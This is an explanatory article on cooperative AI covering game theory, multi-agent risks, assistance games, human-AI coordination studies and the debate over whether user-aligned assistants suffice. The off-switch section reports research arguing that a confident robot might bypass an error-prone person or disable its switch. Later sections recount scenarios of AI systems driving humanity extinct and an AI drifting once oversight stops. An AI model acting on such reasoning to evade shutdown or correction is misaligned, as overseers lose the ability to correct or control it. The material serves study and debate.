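# Cooperative AI at two scales: one person with an AI assistant, and many actors with AI agents

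## What cooperative AI studies, from one pair to a whole population

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how people, organisations and AI systems can find and keep arrangements that leave all of them better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the agenda-setting paper by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Waterloo, defines the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. The field studies cooperation problems, which are situations in which the parties could all be better off but do not easily get there. Two colleagues who cannot find a time to meet have a cooperation problem. So do governments that would all gain from sharing data on new diseases but each have reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak at home.

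There are other definitions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, describes the field in *What is Cooperative AI?* as work on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and acknowledges on its website that defining this notion precisely still requires research. Tilli (2024), in *Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner*, written while she worked at the foundation, reported that people in the field did not agree on a single definition. The version of cooperative intelligence she found most useful was an agent's ability to reach its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of other agents. The 2020 definition is easier to apply, since one can ask whether all the parties in a given situation ended up better off. However, several arrangements may improve on the present one and split the gains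 differently, and "joint welfare" alone is not enough to choose among them.

### From one pair to many

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the field's range with six drawings. The simplest shows two people with a cooperation problem and no AI. In the next, AI is a tool, a translation program that lets the two people talk, and nobody needs to think of the program as having goals. A more capable system is easier to think of as an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with little supervision. Their example is an assistant that answers much of a person's email as well as a human assistant would. The person an agent acts for is its principal, and the drawing places the principal above the agent because the principal's wishes have priority.

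Two such pairs can then interact. At first the people deal with each other with help from their agents. As the agents improve, they do more of the dealing themselves, as when self-driving cars settle which goes first. The remaining drawings show a whole population. One includes a planner, who tries to improve results for everybody by changing a social media platform or a public policy. The other shows organisations, which have cooperation problems both internally and with each other.

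Traffic shows how much the planner's view differs from the individual's. A navigation app that serves one driver looks for her fastest route, given what everyone else is doing. A planner asks whether some assignment of routes would leave every driver better off than if each chose alone, and whether drivers would stick to it.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish vertical from horizontal coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal and its agent, and only the principal's preferences count. Horizontal coordination, which they call the heart of the field, is among several principals whose preferences all count. They place alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its principal intends, largely outside the field, because cooperative AI takes the parties' basic preferences as given and studies what the parties can then achieve together.

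If alignment succeeds, the person and the agent have a pure common interest, meaning that whatever is better for one is better for the other. They have nothing to bargain over, and neither gains by lying or breaking a promise, which is why Dafoe and colleagues call this an edge case among cooperation problems. An agent aligned with its user in this sense cares about other people only as much as the user does.

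Even the edge case of one person with one AI system can be hard, because the agent has to find out what its user wants and people often cannot say. The 2020 agenda discusses research on this problem, including assistance games, in which a machine learns a person's preferences while working with that person. This blurs the line between cooperative AI and alignment. Tilli, answering a reader of her essay, counted cooperation between people and machines as part of the field but called the case of one person with one AI system less central. In 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors restated the case for the field in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, they urge work on systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action, whereas most AI research trains autonomous systems in a world without other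 parties. The University of Waterloo, in its notice of the comment, describes the aim as AI that aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values, which sounds closer to alignment than the 2020 paper does.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a horizontal problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders, A and B, have agreed to exchange goods, and each must ship before seeing what the other has sent. A trader cooperates by sending what was promised and defects by sending something cheaper. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

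| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives A one more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 2 by cooperating.

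Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. A trader who switched to cooperating while the other kept defecting would drop from 1 to 0. This is the game's only equilibrium. If both traders cooperate, either can go from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that trader can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and here both traders would do better under mutual cooperation.

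The traders have mixed motives: their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer getting 2 each to getting 1 each, but the outcome that is best for A, where A gets 3, is worst for B, who gets 0. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if nobody cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues use different payoffs in the same order, so the argument is the same.

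Dafoe and colleagues argue that mixed motives are common, starting with the simplest games, which have two players and two options each. There are 144 such games if we consider only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and the great majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain something together, if only against the third. These counts don't show how often each kind of game occurs in life, but the paper states a belief that pure conflict is relatively rare there too, which seems reasonable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course page *Mixed Motive Settings* makes the same point with families, workplaces and sports teams, where people's goals partly match and partly conflict.

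AI's famous successes in games with several players came in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are games of pure conflict because one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. They sorted papers by keywords and call the method a rough proxy, so the gap matters more than the exact figures. At the opposite extreme, where agents share a goal, the foundation expects commercial incentives to drive much of the progress. It gives this as one reason to concentrate on mixed motives.

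### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the ways to help the parties reach a better outcome into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and they give a small game for each.

Understanding means adequately accounting for the consequences of one's actions and for what others believe, want and are likely to do. Suppose two researchers are choosing a topic. One strictly prefers topic C, and the other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If both choose C, each gets 1. But if the flexible researcher doesn't know about the colleague's preference and settles on D by mistake, the payoffs drop to 0 and 0.5. Their interests were compatible, so the loss came only from the missing information.

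Knowing the payoffs is not always enough for two players to cooperate. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 55 per cent sure that the other will do the same. Communication solves this problem, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through.

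Talk becomes ineffective when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Either can declare an intention to go straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard. A commitment device solves this by making the declaration binding and visible, so that the other driver does better by swerving (0.5) than by crashing (0). Commitment can also help the two traders cooperate without changing what either of them wants. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by not cooperating, so B cooperates.

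Institutions are sets of rules that structure behaviour. They range from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, through norms that people enforce by disapproval, to courts and constitutions. Some institutions help the parties settle on one of several equilibria. Others change the payoffs or link one encounter to the next. A court that fined each defecting trader 1.5 would turn the 3 in the table into 1.5 and the 1 into −0.5. Each trader would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. Repetition can have a similar effect without a court. If the traders expect to keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about later rounds, each can respond in kind to the other's cooperation or defection, and the threat of retaliation can keep both cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is the harder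 and more important kind of cooperation problem.

Understanding, communication and commitment are mostly skills that one agent can have, and it can also use them to deceive and threaten. Institutions are features of a group, so one well-behaved agent cannot create them alone.

### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, classifies risks by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable.

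Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. The report's demonstration used two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. This shows that agents with the same goal can each follow a sensible rule and still block the ambulance. The result doesn't estimate how often such agents will meet on a real road, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules.

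The report uses "conflict" to mean a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. This includes any outcome of a mixed-motive situation in which someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. Mutual defection, where each trader gets 1, is conflict by this definition, even if neither trader is hostile. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for one user, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can find a table.

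The report's definition of conflict misses some outcomes that are bad for people with weaker agents. Suppose A defects and B cooperates, so that A gets 3 and B gets 0. Although this is bad for B, it doesn't count as conflict, because every other outcome in the table leaves A worse off. Exploitation, in which one party takes most of the gain or causes a loss because another has a weaker agent or poorer information, therefore needs separate attention.

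Collusion is cooperation between parties when others are entitled to have them compete or act independently. If the two traders are rival shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the payoffs can stay the same. But the outcome where each gets 2 is now the bad one, because customers, who are not in the table, pay the higher prices.

Better technology may not affect the three failures in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents become better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes in cases of conflict and collusion, because the agents' objectives are at odds with the result people want.

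### The field today and its central dispute

The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. In June 2026 it launched a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the British state research funder ARIA, for research on large populations of interacting agents deployed by many different actors (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Speakers at the foundation's summer school that August came from Google DeepMind, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and universities in Toronto, Jerusalem and Singapore (*‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026).

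The foundation justifies the fund by arguing that work on the safety and alignment of individual models is insufficient. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents, each aligned with its principal, may together produce disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are very similar. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the logic. If two perfectly aligned agents play it once for their users and cannot make binding promises, each agent serves its user best by defecting, so each user gets a payoff of 1 when both could have received 2 by cooperating.

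The same table can also support the opposing view. Both users would rather have 2, so an agent that serves its user well has a reason to look for a contract, a mediator or a lasting relationship that makes cooperation serve each user's interest. Software might do this faster and more cheaply than people can. Hammond and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AI systems could search a wider range of settlements, monitor agreements and mediate disputes. Evidence can help settle whether agents will find such arrangements, whether the arrangements will hold, and whom they will leave out. The dispute is over whether assistants that each serve their own user are enough for good results among many people, or whether those results also depend on how the agents treat everyone else and on institutions that somebody has to build.

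## Cooperation between one person and one AI assistant

In the dispute over many assistants, people usually assume that each assistant serves its own user well. Serving one person well is already a cooperation problem, even though she has nothing to bargain over with an assistant that pursues only her goals. The assistant may not know what she wants, and she may be unable to tell it. She may also make mistakes that it doesn't expect. Even when both know the goal, they can get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

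### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation mathematically as a game, which later papers call an assistance game. The two players are a person and a "robot", which can be any assistant. In each round, both players see the current state of the world and choose an action. The state and the two actions determine how likely each next state is. Both players then get the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ (theta) that stands for what the person wants.

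Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and has to learn about θ from what the person does. Both players try to maximize the total reward over all rounds, and the designer can choose to discount rewards in later rounds.

The robot always aims to get the person as much reward as it can, but its estimate of what that takes changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning. It should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

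An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers people's goals from their behaviour. It assumes that the person ignores the observer and acts as well as she can for herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove by example that she can sometimes do better than that when a robot is there to help her. In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

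Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take the two staples as a sign that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

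Her choice teaches the robot about θ, and the shared reward is her only incentive to do so. The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to ask questions. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the robot has seen nothing, its best choice is 50 of each, which gives a reward of 50. If it knew θ, it could pick the best option each time and would average about 67.8. Asking for θ is therefore worthwhile if the answer is honest and asking reduces the reward by less than about 17.8.

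In a simulated test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating a navigation task to a robot. One demonstrator collected as much reward as possible, which could mean going straight to the most valuable spot and staying there. The other gave up some reward to show the robot more, for instance by also visiting a second valuable area. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots did better after seeing the second kind of demonstration. They did best when they assumed that the demonstrator was good at the task but not perfect. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows how a person ought to teach but didn't test how people actually teach.

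Solving such games took too much computation for all but tiny examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person again taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

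Such solutions are not yet enough for a working assistant, because the best pair of strategies assumes that the two players agreed beforehand on how to interpret each other's actions. In the office-supplies example, making one of each means "about equal" only if the robot interprets it that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow her half of the plan, and they leave the coordination problem to later research.

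### When an assistant should let a person switch it off

Uncertainty about the goal also gives an assistant a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot considering one action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

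Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person always decides correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is worth 6 because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot prefers this because she has information that it lacks and they have the same goal, so it needs no built-in tendency to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a rational person decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

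A confident robot also does better by waiting, but only slightly, and a robot that is certain gains nothing. If the chance of +10 is 99 per cent, acting at once is worth 9.7 on average and waiting is worth 9.9.

The thin margin matters once the person makes mistakes. If she is equally likely to decide wrongly whether the action is good or bad, waiting in the original example is still worth 2.5 when she is wrong a quarter of the time, and it beats switching off until she is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. But the robot that is 99 per cent sure should bypass her if she is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time, and few people are that reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

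The paper's model of human error is more realistic than a fixed error rate because the person errs mostly when little is at stake. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, its incentive to wait is one product minus another. The first is the variance of those beliefs times how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's true value. The second is the size of the action's expected value times the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess.

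This makes the argument less reassuring about more capable assistants, which will often have good reason to be more certain. Designers could keep an assistant less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might do best to disable the switch, find out what the action is worth and then decide for itself. The argument also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, but someone approving a long computer program that an assistant wrote may have little idea. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps this assumption when it restates the rules.

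### Working with an unfamiliar partner

An assistant that knows the goal still has to work out who does what. In the 2010s researchers had great success with self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that self-play suits competition much better than cooperation. In a game of pure conflict, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. In their example, an agent aims for a payoff of 8 that depends on a perfect partner, and gets 1 when the partner chooses badly.

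They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in a dish, as often as they can in 400 time steps. The five kitchens included a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither can serve a soup alone. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others in a population of agents that trained together. A third type trained with a simple model of human play, which the researchers had built from recordings of people playing together.

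The agents that had trained only with other agents scored very well when paired with other such agents and far worse with a separate model of a human player. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agents that had trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the other two. Their overall advantage over each of the other types was statistically significant.

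The self-play agents failed in mundane ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept bumping into anyone who went the other way, until that person gave up and moved. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and would stand waiting for its soup while the person was busy filling the other. The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. If so, some of the teams' measured success came from human effort.

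In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues traced the problem to arbitrary conventions. For example, you and a stranger might have to each pull one of ten levers without talking. You each score 1 if you both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if you both pull the tenth, and 0 if you pull different levers. Two copies of an agent that train together will settle on one of the first nine and always score 1, but a separately trained pair will probably settle on a different one. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11, so both should pull the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out.

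Other-play trains agents to look for that kind of solution. The researchers applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints about colour and number. The maximum score is 25. In each training game, the two agents saw the card colours under different random relabellings. This breaks private codes such as "a hint about blue means discard your first card" but leaves the plain meaning of a hint intact.

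Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired agents that had not trained together. The extra task in the table is to predict whether a card is playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

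Scores with a familiar partner barely predict scores with a stranger. The table also shows that other-play accounts for only part of the improvement, because the extra task alone helped more than other-play alone.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent, losing all their lives in 45 per cent of games, and 9.15 with the self-play agent, losing all their lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent did much better with separately trained agents of its own design, averaging 20.99. How well an agent plays with similar agents is therefore a weak guide to how well it plays with people, although the players were not experts and their skill level may explain some of the drop.

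Other-play requires knowledge of which features of a game are interchangeable, such as the colours in Hanabi. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) argued that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead trained a sequence of agents, each learning to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success, but it became competitive once all the agents were trained at the same time. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents learn a broader class of symmetries for themselves.

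Agents can also fail by assuming that everyone wants the highest score. In an *Overcooked* example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but an agent from a varied training population adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. Later agents improved. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents, and in the ring-shaped kitchen only CoMeDi beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner.

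### Training assistants to find the goal

Today's language models learn from human writing, so they probably start with more human conventions than the *Overcooked* agents did. But their usual training gives them less reason to find out what a particular user wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses and training favours the kind they rate highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards responses that merely look good and discourages clarifying questions, because raters judge one response at a time. Assistance games avoid both problems in theory, but researchers had previously solved such games only for small worlds with a handful of possible goals.

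Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person has a particular house in mind, out of more than 10^400 possible houses, and the assistant sees only what the person builds. The pair earns a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake.

A simulated person working alone finished 71 per cent of the house on average, and an assistant trained with a standard learning method did not increase that share. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building. In the assistance game, the person and the assistant share the same reward, which removes that incentive.

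AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to test possible moves. The method also needs a realistic simulated person to practise with. To create one, the researchers recorded five people building houses and combined a model that imitated them with some planning. The imitation model alone built too slowly, and simulated people that only maximised reward built much faster than real people.

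With this simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper built about 3 per cent. Real participants then built the same house once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. They rated the helpers' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the rest.

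This is good evidence that the theory can produce a helpful assistant in a complicated setting, but weaker evidence against current chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues had no full version of training from human feedback to compare it with. The builders in their study also had a definite house to copy, while people who ask an assistant for help often work out what they want along the way.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to conversation. When the language model being trained produces a response, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The response is then scored on how that conversation goes. The score combines success at the user's hidden goal, a penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and another language model's rating of the user's experience. A clarifying question may look less helpful than a draft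 at first but still score higher because it improves later drafts.

The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the original model instructed to ask questions. The best trained version for each task raised accuracy on mathematics from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent and the share of working programs on coding problems from 11 to 14 per cent. Ratings of interactivity rose more, but training had rewarded something close to that rating, so the rise is less informative. The instruction alone helped a little and sometimes led the model to ask unnecessary questions.

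The trial with people is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write documents with different assistants. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

People also adjust how closely they work with an assistant. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 249,834 real conversations and found that people kept the lead in most of them. They engaged more actively as the stakes rose, and conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about throwaway ones. This roughly fits the off-switch game, since checking is most useful where a mistake would do the most harm. However, high-stakes tasks may also be harder, which would make conversations longer anyway.

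### Whether the pair does better than either alone

An assistant can improve a person's performance even if the two together perform worse than the assistant alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60 per cent of cases correctly, a program 80 per cent, and the doctor with the program 75 per cent. The program raises the doctor's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but the pair is still 5 points less accurate than the program alone.

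Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, mostly with systems that predate generative AI. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

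Language models might have changed this. Unlike a program that outputs one prediction, they can explain their output, answer questions and take on parts of a job. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. The 420 papers they included barely overlap with the earlier set.

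| Comparison, in standard deviations | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses agree on the direction of both effects. Their margins of error overlap in each row, so the table doesn't show that teams got worse. The 2026 figure of −0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments test the AI alone. Results also vary widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and call for larger independent checks. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the studies probably used models that were already out of date.

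The losses most likely occur because people overrule a better system when it is right, or follow it when it is wrong. This resembles the off-switch game with a person who makes mistakes. Capable assistants still have reason to consult their users, however. Experimenters can score an AI working alone only on tasks where they already know what counts as success. In an assistance game only the user knows that, so an assistant working alone may do the wrong task very well. The experiments also provide little evidence about what people learn or forget when they rely on AI.

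Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation across studies that differ in other ways. Three experiments from 2026 directly vary how people and AI work together. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, people and OpenAI's GPT-5 swap or share the roles of giving coding instructions and selecting results. *Human Tool* compares two assistants that differ only in whether they can call on the person for help, as they would call a piece of software. For *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, researchers gave 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap the same Microsoft assistant and randomly assigned pairs of them to use it freely or to follow a set method. Designs like these can separate the effect of a better way of working from that of a better model.

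### What the two-player setting leaves out

All of this work is about vertical coordination, between one principal and its agent. An assistance game has a single θ, which belongs to one person, and the assistant is assumed to share that person's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with an employee, who has desires of his own. In their model, any misalignment comes from what the robot doesn't know. A real assistant shares its user's payoff only to the extent that its training achieved this. CollabLLM's training score, for example, was based partly on another model's rating of the conversation.

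Effects on people outside the pair count only if the user cares about those people. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user and −50 to her neighbour. The assistant proposes it and waits for her decision, as it should in the off-switch game. If she cares only about herself, she lets it go ahead, and both players have met all of the theory's requirements.

Adding the neighbour as a second principal would be a significant change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot could try to maximise the collective benefit of several people with competing aims, but leave this to future work. Even if the robot learned exactly what each person wanted, it would still need a rule for weighing one person's 10 against another's 50. And if the neighbour had his own assistant, each assistant could serve its user faithfully while working against the other.

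## The view that assistants aligned with their users will be enough

When a deal would leave two rival users both better off, each user's assistant has a reason to look for it. People who hold the alignment-first view conclude that the hard part is building assistants that really serve their users, and that good results among many people will mostly follow. The strong form of the view holds that aligned assistants would be enough by themselves. Its defenders have mostly argued the weaker claim that aligned assistants would remove most of the danger, so work on alignment helps more than research on how agents interact.

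### Alignment as the bottleneck

Much of the dispute goes back to two essays by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) argued that aligning one system with one person is not enough to protect humanity from extinction, and that companies already have strong reasons to work on this kind of alignment. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy were among those who replied in the comments.

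A few months later, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) told several stories in which many AI systems share power and humanity dies out. In one, programs that run businesses for themselves become very good at bargaining. They give people free houses and food, so few people object to them. Some of the programs then cover the Earth with factories until farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. Critch blames a process, the competitive pressure to produce, which continues no matter which agents carry it out.

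People who put alignment first reply that the agents in this story are already misaligned. Critch himself describes the programs' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to yield productive business practices. If every company instead had an AI chief executive with the same goals as its shareholders, these executives would still automate, trade and produce a great deal, because that makes shareholders richer. But shareholders also need to breathe, so if oxygen ran short, the AI executives would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for the factories.

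A company that spends money on people falls behind competitors that reinvest everything, but it may fall behind slowly. Suppose one group of owners reinvests 95 per cent of its income, everyone else reinvests 99 per cent, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time everyone else is 10,000 times richer, the first group is about 6,900 times richer. It has lost roughly a third of its relative position, but the amount it spends on living well has also grown about 6,900 times. On these numbers, owners who care about people can keep up with their competitors for a very long time.

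The calculation assumes that caring about people costs a few per cent of income. The disadvantage could be much larger if caring about people slows an actor down. For example, a board might meet its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. If rival boards drop such meetings to move faster, this board might drop them too, although every board would have preferred that they all keep meeting. The AI warns that it will now serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead.

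Much of the disagreement is about whether that AI counts as aligned. One side says it more or less does, because it followed an informed instruction, and that the failure lies in how the boards interact. The alignment-first side says that an agent that drifts from what its board wants as soon as the meetings stop is a clear case of misalignment. On this view, a properly aligned agent would keep pursuing the board's long-term interests unsupervised, and would tell the board that the whole industry was heading for an outcome no board wanted.

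The alignment-first answer is persuasive as a definition, but it sets a much higher standard for alignment. An agent that gets 99.99 per cent of its decisions right has about a 37 per cent chance of getting 10,000 in a row right, so it has to notice and undo its own mistakes. If "aligned" means staying faithful for years without correction, aligned assistants would prevent more disasters but be harder to build than the assistants that competing companies are likely to settle for.

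Governments can also step in where boards fail. They regulate companies over far smaller harms than extinction, and a handful of states hold most of the world's economic and military power, so few parties would have to agree. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that the present course was going to kill them along with everyone else. Defenders of the view compare this to nuclear war, which leaders have avoided partly because they would die in it themselves. Climate change is a less hopeful comparison, because much of the harm falls on other people and comes later.

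Defenders concede that leaders with honest advisers might still knowingly take enormous risks. They also concede that their argument based on a few powerful states would fail if AI let small firms or countries match those states' power before anyone could stop them.

People who put alignment first also see coordination among aligned agents as much the same problem as coordination among people, so they expect better human institutions to help more than new techniques for training groups of agents. They think aligned assistants could do some of the remaining work on cooperation themselves. An assistant that could run a company could probably also do research on bargaining, and it might even redesign itself so that other agents could trust it, if it saw some chance that they would do the same.

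*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning AI systems doesn't sufficiently address the risk that bargaining between them will break down catastrophically, and that people cannot safely leave the systems to solve this themselves. It also claims that today's developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that come after them. Timing seems important because delegating the problem works only if the agents settle how they will bargain before they are in a serious dispute.

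### Cheap bargaining

The economic argument for this view starts from an idea Ronald Coase made famous in 1960. When one person's activity harms another, the two can bargain over it, and if bargaining costs nothing, they will reach the outcome worth most to them in total.

Suppose a party is worth 40 to the host and costs the neighbour 60. If the host is entitled to hold it, the neighbour can pay him 50 to cancel, which leaves each of them better off by 10. Any payment between 40 and 60 would work, and the total gain is always 20. If the neighbour is instead entitled to quiet, the host would have to pay her at least 60 for a party worth 40 to him, so he doesn't hold it. The evening is quiet in both cases, and the entitlement only determines whether the neighbour has to pay for that.

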